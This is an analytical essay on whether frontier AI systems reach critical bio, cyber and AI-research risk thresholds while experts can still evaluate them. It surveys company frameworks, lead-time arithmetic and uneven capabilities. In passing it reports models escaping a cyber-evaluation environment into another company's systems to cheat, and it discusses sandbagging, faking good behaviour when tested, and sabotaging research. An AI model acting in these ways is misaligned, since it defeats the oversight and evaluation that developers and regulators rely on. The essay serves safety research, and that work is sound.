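# Whether AI Systems Cross Critical Risk Thresholds Before They Exceed Expert Judgment

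## The dispute, the thresholds and what it means to exceed expert judgment

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test whether new models could help someone do harm on a very large scale by making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or automating AI research so that stronger systems arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. A critical threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government has named as the point where severe harm becomes possible and stronger safeguards are due. OpenAI uses "Critical", with a capital letter, as the name for the higher of its two levels.

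All of this assumes that people can find out what a system can do. Capability verification means establishing what a system can and cannot do. Motivation verification means establishing what it is disposed to pursue, including when nobody is testing it. The claim that capabilities are easier to verify than motivations is called the verification asymmetry, and company policy already relies on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic writes that this argument can be fairly simple at first and rest heavily on what the models cannot do, with evidence about their inclination to deceive added later, as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

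The dispute over whether this is a sound footing runs in four steps:

1. People can establish what an AI system is able to do more easily than what it wants.
2. This advantage fades once systems surpass the people who test them, since a tester who understands a task less well than the system does may be unable to set a telling test or to mark the answer.
3. The fading comes too late to matter, because systems cross the dangerous thresholds while experts can still judge their performance.
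4. AI systems have uneven abilities. A system may far exceed experts at a skill on which a threshold depends while it trails them in plenty of others, so nobody can assume that the threshold comes first.

The argument depends mostly on the ordering claim, which is that in a given domain a system crosses the risk threshold at a time T and expert judgment fails at a later time J. During the interval between them, the lead, experts can still assess a system that is already dangerous. The claim could hold in one domain and fail in another. The length of the lead also matters, because a regulator could do little in two weeks. Other critics accept the order but reply that catching the first crossing is not enough, for instance because a later system might deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging).

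People inside the companies share some of these worries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post on the pace of AI progress in September 2026. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI has growing trouble determining the full ability of its models, which can be better than people at some things and hard to assess at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows this unevenness within one occupation. The company's coding agents complete research tasks unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the software that serves finished models to users.

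### Why a capability is easier to check than a motive

A system demonstrates a capability by succeeding at a task that requires it. If it recovers the password to an encrypted file, it can recover such passwords, even if testers distrust the system. The password is ground truth, meaning a result that testers can verify without an expert's opinion. They still have to rule out luck and leaked answers, as in any exam.

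*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an incident from July 2026. OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This spoiled the evaluation as a measurement, but it showed more convincingly than a score would have that the models had the kind of ability OpenAI had set out to measure.

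Good behaviour gives much weaker evidence, because several motives produce it. Suppose a model refuses to help with a nerve agent. It may be averse to the harm, it may have learned to refuse requests that contain certain words, or it may have recognised a test and worked out which answer its developers want. The transcript looks the same in each case, so a thousand more like it would not show which explanation is right.

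Training widens the difference. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples of the task. This penalises poor answers and pushes the model towards its full ability, unless the model can somehow interfere with the process. Training does not put the same pressure on a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons, because its answers already score as highly as those of a sincerely well-behaved model. Developers also have no set of correct answers about a model's motives to train it against.

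The argument does depend on having an answer key for the capability. One exists for passwords and chess games, but for a research plan or a molecule design, the nearest thing is often an expert's opinion. Critics focus their objections on these cases.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One verified success can rule a capability in, meaning it shows that a system has the capability, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is much harder to interpret, which makes it difficult to rule a capability out, or show that the system lacks it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, notes that a low score may reflect a real limit of the model, poor elicitation, or safeguards that suppressed the answers and that nobody tried hard enough to get round. Elicitation means getting a system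 to show its full ability, through better instructions, tools or extra training.

Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore also requires assuming that a system with that capability would have passed the test. This assumption is plausible when the test is clearly easier than causing the harm. For example, a model that cannot answer basic laboratory questions probably could not guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Once a model answers all the questions, the test is saturated, meaning it is too easy to tell strong systems apart, and the developer can no longer use it to rule the capability out. The developer still cannot conclude that the model has the capability, because answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results, if any, would support either conclusion, and what would lead them to consider their own conclusions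 false.

Many official statements leave some doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a model then in development. Anthropic (2026) had written in February that one of its models did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risk with the determination so that it would not depend on those assessments alone. The time T in the ordering claim is when a system gains the capability. A company's announcement can come earlier, as a precaution, or later, once the company has the evidence.

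### How expert grading runs out

Chess illustrates the fading advantage most clearly. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to evaluate chess programs. The best of them, Mac Hack VI, wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. The obvious method is to have grandmasters judge whether a program finds the best move, or at least avoids blunders. This method would have worked for decades and ranked the programs fairly accurately by strength.

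Having grandmasters grade a chess program's moves would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later, every serious engine was stronger than every human, and human grades were useless. Having grandmasters play the engines would not have helped either, since a grandmaster who loses every game cannot necessarily tell a slightly stronger opponent from a vastly stronger one. Instead, people rank engines by their results against each other. Those rankings show that chess programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

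The failure would not have been obvious, because the grandmasters could have gone on filling in their sheets, marking any move too deep for them as a mistake. This didn't happen in chess because who won a game is a matter of fact, and strong engines can always play each other. Manheim allows that mathematics may avoid the problem too, since people can check a proof they could not have found. He is more worried about medicine. A system that spots a cancer no radiologist can see will score worse than the radiologists, unless somebody follows up with the patients and notices a year later who fell ill. With treatment, even that delayed correction may never come, because doctors who think a prescription is wrong will not give it and so will not learn that it would have worked.

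Whether this carries over to dangerous capabilities depends on whether one needs to measure how far a system exceeds the best humans, which is Manheim's main concern, or only whether it has reached a fixed threshold. A tester in 1970 could easily have checked whether a chess program could beat a decent club player, regardless of whether humans could still grade such programs thirty years later. The ordering claim amounts to saying that AI systems reach the dangerous thresholds while experts can still judge them.

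People have also tried to find a yardstick like the engine tournament for general-purpose systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and that the company favours basing them on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and no expert has to grade the predictions because the text itself contains the answer. But Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code. A better perplexity score also does not show whether a model can build a weapon.

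### Three things that "exceeding expert judgment" can mean

Expert judgment is the ability of qualified people to design a telling test, grade the result and interpret what it shows. When critics speak of systems that exceed it, they may have any of three situations in mind:

- The system outperforms the experts: it does the task better, faster or more cheaply than they do.
- The experts cannot grade its output. They look at the answer and do not know whether it is good.
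- The experts cannot build a test that it fails.

Outperforming experts at a task does not by itself leave them unable to judge the results, although the argument for a fading advantage tends to rest on that inference. A bank manager can check a safecracker's work by looking at whether the safe is open. Similarly, a security specialist who would have needed weeks to get into a network can see at once that a system got in within hours. These tasks have a ground truth, so experts can grade the result even when they are worse at the task.

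Experts can sometimes obtain ground truth on questions where their own opinion would be unreliable. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A biologist might have no idea whether a given estimate is sensible, but it can be checked against the experiment's result. The sample is small, and each additional question would require another finished but unpublished experiment.

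A model can outperform experts while they are still able to devise tests it finds hard, although the most striking case from 2026 comes close to an exception. Specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. They planted no weaknesses in it and meant it to stay difficult for a long time. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, and again in each of its 12 full attempts. The test had no human defenders, and a technical error gave the model more initial access than the designers intended, but the network still stayed difficult for far less time than they had planned.

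The experts could nonetheless grade the result easily, and they still had harder problems to set. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in separate cyber tests of the same model, no model managed to attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

Grading and test design can also fail independently. If a model gets full marks on every mathematics contest, the contests are too easy to measure further improvement, but anyone with the answer sheet can still mark its work. With long research proposals, examiners may be unable to tell which of two is better, even if the model that wrote them still fails many of their tests.

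If experts cannot grade a system's answers, they cannot rule a capability in, because they cannot recognise success. If they cannot build a test that the system fails, they can no longer rule the capability out or find the system's upper limit, but they can still rule it in, provided the tests the system passed were as demanding as the dangerous task. For the ordering claim, J is therefore best placed at the point when experts can no longer tell whether a system has the dangerous capability. Experts do not reach that point just because a system outperforms them at the task, and saturated tests bring them to it only if those tests were less demanding than the dangerous task.

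### The published thresholds

How early T falls depends on where companies set their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it covers. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up unprecedented pathways, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in November it was still classifying models by the same two levels. The safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts that model at Critical in cyber and High in the other two areas.

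Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July 8, when version 3.4 took effect. The policy has two chemical and biological thresholds, which Anthropic's model documentation labels CB-1 and CB-2. It also has one for automated research, though Anthropic currently assesses only the automation of AI research. The policy lists no separate cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalents are the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, listed below from the September 2025 version.

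| Area | Level | A system reaches it if it can | Relative to expert ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Below |
| | Anthropic, CB-1 | significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | Below |
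| | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Mostly below |
| | Anthropic, CB-2 | stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | At its very top, for a new product |
| | OpenAI, Critical | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help | Above, at least for new threats |
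| Cyber | OpenAI, High | automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | At |
| | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |
| | OpenAI, Critical | find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Above in range and independence |
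| AI research | OpenAI, High | have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | At |
| | Google DeepMind, automation | do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | At |
| | Anthropic, AI research | replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | At for replacement; the doubling is an outcome |
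| | OpenAI, Critical | act as a superhuman research scientist, or bring about a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Above |

The lower biological levels concern uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a task when an AI system helps. Whether a model reaches such a level depends on whom it is helping. CSIS describes this with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials and access the actor already has. AI adds some of the missing rungs. A novice lacks nearly all of them and a state programme lacks few, so the same model can get the state programme through the gate and leave the novice far below it. When the missing rungs are things any competent specialist knows, that specialist is well placed to judge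 whether the model has supplied them, so the claim that AI systems cross risk thresholds before they exceed expert judgment is easiest to defend here.

CB-2 is a harder case. Under the definition Anthropic revised in May 2026, a model reaches this threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it in place of a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The threshold covers only weapons whose consequences could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A system at this level need only match the best experts, so in principle some people could still judge its work. But they would come from the same few hundred specialists, and the design they were judging would by definition be new.

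OpenAI's Critical levels go further. *Path to Astra* describes the cyber level as a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, "without a person guiding each step". Skilled people find and exploit such flaws too, but few human teams could match that breadth and autonomy. A system that crosses a level of this kind already outperforms most experts, so the claim that systems cross critical thresholds before they exceed expert judgment survives only because outperforming experts is different from producing work they cannot grade. In cyber, it helps a great deal that people can test whether an exploit works. There is no equivalent check for a "superhuman research scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay posted online, includes the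 objection that current systems are already superhuman in narrow ways, and that if OpenAI means something different in kind, it should give readers the criterion.

Anthropic concedes more generally that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed a threshold, though it considers AI research easier to assess than other fields of research. Both companies also suggest avoiding the grading problem by measuring the speed of progress instead of the quality of the work. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of baseline progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a normal year and 9 × 9 = 81 in a year at double pace. Doubling the pace of progress is a far stronger condition than doubling each researcher's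 productivity, because twice the input may not yield twice the progress.

A threshold based on the pace of progress is harder to dispute than one based on a panel of graders. It still requires some judgment, because someone must decide whether automation caused the acceleration or the company merely hired more people and bought more chips. It is also slow to confirm. OpenAI's version requires the faster pace to last for several months. A developer that waited to observe the acceleration would learn it had crossed the threshold only after using up part of the lead, which is presumably why Anthropic allows itself to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

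## The case that thresholds are crossed while experts can still judge

The ordering claim is at its strongest as the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. The first dangerous levels lie near or below the ability of human experts.
2. People can usually recognise success at a task more easily than they can achieve it.
3. Applying a threshold takes only a yes or a no, not a measurement of how far above it a system is.
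4. When testers cannot give a confident no, a cautious developer can act as if the answer were yes.

If these claims are true, experts can still recognise a dangerous ability when a system first acquires it, and when they are still unsure, the developer strengthens its safeguards anyway.

This version of the case combines points that several people have published separately. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to making the ordering claim. In the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*, his post on company policies that tie safeguards to test results, he writes that concrete tests of capability are possible now and concrete tests of safety are not. The ordering claim holds only if that stays true until systems become dangerous. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he sketches a scheme in which testers first ask whether the next model might be able to cause a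 catastrophe if it tried, and have to establish whether it would try only if the answer is yes. This scheme presupposes the ordering claim, because it fails if the capability tests stop working before a model becomes dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how developers could decide in advance which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how well people can evaluate it. Neither work contains the whole argument that AI systems will cross critical risk thresholds while experts can still judge them.

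### Danger at the level of a human expert

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire. He helped develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

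Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, mostly considers capabilities comparable to those of at least some people. He asks what would happen if a system matched a human expert of some kind, and people could copy it, run it at scale and deploy it to many users. The danger would then come from the number of copies, even if none was better than the best human. Few people know how to make a given biological weapon, and fewer still would want to, but a system that advises as well as an expert would make that expertise available to everyone with access. In AI research, a top team has at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and a system that could stand in for them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. In both cases, some people could still examine and understand the system's work.

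However, some of the levels that matter most are higher than this. OpenAI's Critical levels are largely above expert ability, and Anthropic's CB-2 is at the very top of it. Karnofsky also makes exceptions. One of his tripwires is a dramatic acceleration in the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, and he concedes that testers could not check for it by comparing a system with human experts, since the system would far exceed them. He suggests giving vulnerability researchers early access to the system and seeing whether they find vulnerabilities significantly faster. This is a good test for software flaws, because people can confirm and count them. It is less useful for a new pathogen, so the premise supports the ordering claim mainly for the lower levels.

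The premise is also true partly because Karnofsky chooses to consider only human-like abilities. He wants to avoid speculating about systems that can affect the world in arbitrary ways, and he wants tripwires that systems might reach soon. Those are sensible reasons to limit the list, but they don't show that every serious danger first appears at a level people can judge.

### Recognising success

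Finding the two prime factors of a very large number takes a great deal of work, but checking them takes a single multiplication. Many tasks, though not all, are similarly easier to check than to do. One working attack is enough to show that a program has a security hole, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

This exception only slightly weakens the claim that thresholds are crossed while experts can still judge, because a tester needs to see only one break-in to know that a model can break into a network. It is harder to decide whether a program the model wrote is safe to run. Experts may therefore still be able to show that a system is dangerous long after they can no longer approve its work.

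Carlsmith's essay is about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of making such systems pursue what people intend. He thinks the answer depends heavily on whether people can evaluate the results, and he distinguishes three kinds of research:

- "Number-go-up" work has a clear quantitative measure, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. Research on making AI more capable has a lot of this.
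- "Normal science" involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or an interpretation fits the data. People have a good record of answering them, thanks to experiments and mathematics.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, gives people little to go on except thinking and arguing. Their record here is much weaker, and disagreements last.

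Carlsmith decides whether research is conceptual by how people can check it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and follow its mathematics.

He does not apply these categories to dangerous capabilities, but they fit fairly well. Breaking into a network resembles number-go-up work, since the attacker either gets in or does not. Weapons biology is normal science without the decisive experiment, because nobody can ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen. Karnofsky proposes substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. AI research includes all three kinds. An engineer can measure whether a change to training helped, but whether a research programme is worth two years of effort is closer to a conceptual question, and the premise is weakest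 there.

Carlsmith expects people to find research at the level of top human experts substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman research. He doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could assess a new piece of string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it, and string theorists might be just as unable to assess superhuman string theory. If AI systems first become dangerous at or below the level of the best experts, testers only have to evaluate the easier kind of work. Even then, they may disagree about what good work looks like, and Carlsmith asks whose standard of "top human" should count.

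Carlsmith also raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on how capable the model is. People judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. A reviewer may reliably catch an employee's honest mistakes and still miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. Scientists have a good record of evaluating research, but they have rarely faced widespread sabotage. The problem is smaller for capability tests than for research that people intend to rely on, because a model cannot fake a recovered password. It could decline to recover one, but Carlsmith treats that as a separate problem.

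People may still be able to check part of an answer when no one can check all of it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes judging answers through specific, falsifiable claims about them, each limited enough for a person to verify. Someone who cannot follow a long proof may be able to confirm that one step in it is wrong. The method depends on what the paper calls "witness-admitting" domains, where such a check is meaningful even if nobody understands the whole answer, and the paper cautions against using it elsewhere. Mathematics is a natural candidate, but a plan for a new pathogen may contain no single step whose correctness settles whether the pathogen would work.

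### A yes or a no

A developer deciding whether to lock down a model does not need the measurement that Manheim's grandmasters cannot make, because the developer would do much the same whether the model had passed the threshold by a little or a lot.

However, tests are much better at showing that a system has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) expresses this familiar point mathematically, describing each agent, human or machine, by the inputs it can tell apart. Imagine a wine taster examining a candidate. If the candidate confuses two wines that the examiner can distinguish, the examiner notices, because the candidate gives one answer where there should be two. If the candidate can distinguish two wines that taste the same to the examiner, the candidate can give them the same name and the examiner will never know. Even exhaustive testing therefore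 establishes only a minimum for the candidate's ability.

Evaluators can show that a system has crossed a threshold by establishing a minimum level of capability above it, but they need a maximum to show that it has not. The same paper notes that a group of evaluators can distinguish everything that any one of its members can, and possibly more. A panel of specialists would therefore miss less than a single examiner, but it would still have a limit.

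Broader assessments agree that testers struggle to rule out harmful capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests in general were not yet sufficient to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science as "not fully mature" and most risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case. The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise.

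### Acting without a confident no

Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He suggests leaving a buffer by applying safeguards when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. He also wants people to describe "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle build and run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still lack the real capability, but testers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act accordingly. OpenAI expressed this kind of reasoning in its "cannot rule out" announcement of August 2026.

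But if nobody can ever completely rule out a capability, then "cannot rule out" is true of every model, including harmless ones. A developer who always acted on it would never release anything. The limit evals partly address this problem by helping the developer judge how much doubt remains. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold. If a model passes, the developer gives it a harder test, and when no harder test exists, the developer stops assuming the model is below the threshold. This lets developers be cautious and still release some models, but only as long as someone keeps producing harder tests.

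Developers may also not act when a threshold is crossed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment someone might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if a system showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had some ability to act as an agent. Systems have since met such conditions, and the essay proposes that people behave as though they had made those commitments. Someone could reply that these triggers were far too loose, and that Karnofsky's list is restricted to capabilities that could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars of damage or more. But a developer in 2030 might well find today's triggers too loose as well.

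Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation will be necessary. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause releasing a company if a competitor that ignored the rules were close to building more capable models. The premise therefore describes what a cautious developer could do, and there may not be many cautious developers. These doubts about developers do not show that experts would be unable to judge the system.

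### How long the lead would last

All four premises could be true and the lead could still be too short to use. A simple calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that a system's ability is a single quantity that doubles every D months, that the threshold lies at level a, and that expert judgment fails at level b. Getting from a to b takes log₂(b/a) doublings, so

lead = D × log₂(b/a).

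If experts can no longer judge a system once its ability reaches four times the threshold level, its ability must double twice after crossing the threshold to reach that point. That takes 8 months if ability doubles every 4 months, and 4 months if it doubles every 2 months.

| Judgment fails at | Lead if D is 4 months | Lead if D is 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| half the threshold level | −4 months | −2 months |
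| twice the threshold level | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 64 times | 24 months | 12 months |

A negative lead means that experts lose the ability to judge the system before it becomes dangerous. The table also shows that if experts can judge systems twice as capable as before, the lead grows by only one doubling period, whereas halving the doubling period halves the entire lead.

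A new test can take months to build. The UK specialists needed five months for Zero Energy, and Karnofsky allows about a year for a limit eval. With a lead of 8 months, a team that started building a network like Zero Energy at the crossing would have three months left to run the test and act on it. With a lead of 4 months, the team would finish a month after experts had lost the ability to interpret the result. A test that takes a full year to build would be too late in both cases. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities may be critical on a timescale of several months.

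Work can start before a threshold is crossed. Each month of preparation beforehand is worth as much as an extra month of lead, which is a strong practical argument for describing limit evals early. Doing so requires testers to know roughly what the system will be able to do when they finish.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured a or b for any real threshold. The most important assumption is that ability is a single quantity. If the skill that makes a system dangerous grows at a different rate from the skills that make it hard to judge, there is no single ratio b/a, and the formula cannot give the order of events.

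The doubling time may not stay constant either. If AI systems speed up AI research so that the first doubling takes 4 months and the second takes 2, the lead falls from 8 months to 6. But b might also rise. Carlsmith discusses ways for AI systems to help people evaluate work, such as splitting an evaluation into small pieces or having two systems argue in front of a human judge, though he considers it an open question how far these methods can go. The formula also assumes smooth progress, while developers test one model at a time. If one model falls just short of the threshold and its successor is already beyond expert judgment, developers have no model to test during the lead.

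### How far detection falls behind

The lead begins when a system crosses the threshold, but some of it passes before testers notice. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay. It too treats danger as a single quantity, y, which rises as systems improve. Each test targets one level of danger, and a function r(y) gives the sensitivity of testing at each level. In the model, a system always fails tests aimed above its true level, so there are no false alarms. Testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which it passes a test.

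From this it follows that when the true level has risen from the threshold y* to y, the probability that testers have still not noticed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

This expression includes only tests aimed between the threshold and the system's true level. Adding tests below the threshold would not change the probability.

In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 in each time step. With sensitive tests at every level, testers who detect the crossing do so after an average of 0.5 steps. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average is 1.5 steps, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1. (A constant sensitivity of 0.5 gives exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 0.08.)

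A miss becomes much more likely if the testers have few tests above the threshold. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 at level 6 and above, the chance of a miss rises to 0.4 for the less sensitive set of tests. If the threshold itself lies in the range with few tests, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

The premise that a threshold requires only a yes-or-no judgment needs qualifying, because experts must also design the tests. According to Karnofsky, most evaluations in 2024 used tasks much easier than causing a catastrophe. In the model, such tests cannot show that a threshold has been crossed, so experts have to design harder ones while they still can.

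The delay that Bova and colleagues describe can be compared with the lead if one unit of danger equals one doubling of ability, an assumption they do not make. If judgment again fails at four times the threshold level, the lead is two doublings, or 8 months when ability doubles every 4 months. A delay of 0.5 units leaves one and a half doublings, or 6 months. With weaker testing, the delay is 1.5 units, which leaves half a doubling, or 2 months, so three quarters of the lead would pass before anyone knew the threshold had been crossed.

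Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests can produce false alarms, and the sensitivity of existing tests is so hard to infer that the researchers did not do a full case study. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what delays detection than of how long the delay will be. For a fixed budget, they recommend balancing tests near the current estimated level of danger with tests for more severe dangers.

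Competition may instead lead developers to invest less in new tests as their systems improve. In one simulation of this commercial pressure, the early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the error shrinks. Then systems outgrow those tests, and the estimates fall far too low just past the threshold. Bova and colleagues think this pattern may be especially dangerous if the early accuracy has convinced people that they understand the risk.

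## The case that uneven capabilities break the ordering

The lead calculation treats ability as a single quantity, but real systems have many abilities that grow at different rates. Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, with little relation to how hard people find it (Mollick, 2025, *The Shape of AI*). Researchers now often call this unevenness "jaggedness".

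Most harmful projects involve several kinds of work. Someone making a biological weapon would have to choose a design, obtain materials, carry out laboratory procedures and troubleshoot failures. Suppose a system produces better designs than any specialist but gives worse troubleshooting advice than a novice. Experts can still easily grade its troubleshooting but can no longer grade its designs. This system has no single date J at which expert judgment fails, because judgment has already failed for design and may hold for years for troubleshooting. The claim that T comes before J has no definite meaning until someone specifies which part of the project J refers to.

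### Uneven compared with people

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unevenness. For each task, it takes the difference between the model's score and the human average, and divides it by the standard deviation of human scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, is 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. Its index is lower, at 0.91, because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. The example uses only two tasks, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about the models.

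A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of zero, and so does one that is equally far below. People are uneven too, and a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. For this reason Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept", although they also describe it as a structural property of the way developers currently build and scale models. These claims are compatible because the way developers build a model shapes its strengths and weaknesses, and comparison with people determines which of them look strange. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) also defines jaggedness relative to humans, and observes that people who judge AI by its best performance form different outlooks from people who judge it by its worst.

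Unevenness matters to the ordering claim even if it partly reflects the use of humans as the yardstick, because the claim is about how systems compare with human judges. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people become more capable as their technology and education improve, so they define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010. Improvement in human capability supports the ordering claim, because experts with better instruments or AI assistance may be able to judge work that they couldn't before.

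The jaggedness index is of limited use for finding J. In their worked example, Morris and colleagues cap every result at three standard deviations so that extreme scores do not outweigh the rest. A system 3 standard deviations above people therefore gets the same result as one 30 above. The index can show weak skills catching up, but not how far strong skills have moved beyond the experts.

Some people expect the unevenness to fade, for example because AI systems will automate AI research and then fix their own remaining weaknesses. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner accepts that this may be right but thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, though they accept that it could be an artefact of the present moment. It would challenge the ordering claim even if it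 lasted only until systems cross the thresholds.

### When the last missing skill arrives

"Human level" is a poor marker for danger. The lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the harm depends on that ability. By the time a system matches people at everything, it will be far better than they are at many things. Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects.

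The same reasoning applies to a harmful task that needs several skills. The first system to have all of them will probably have had some of them for a while, and those will have kept improving. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill doubles every 4 months and that the last skill reaches expert level 12 months after the first. By then the first skill has doubled three times, to 8 times expert level. If experts can't grade a skill beyond 4 times their own level, they stopped being able to grade this one 4 months before the system became dangerous. The longer a weakness lasts, the further the other skills move beyond the experts, so it may be less of a safety margin than it appears.

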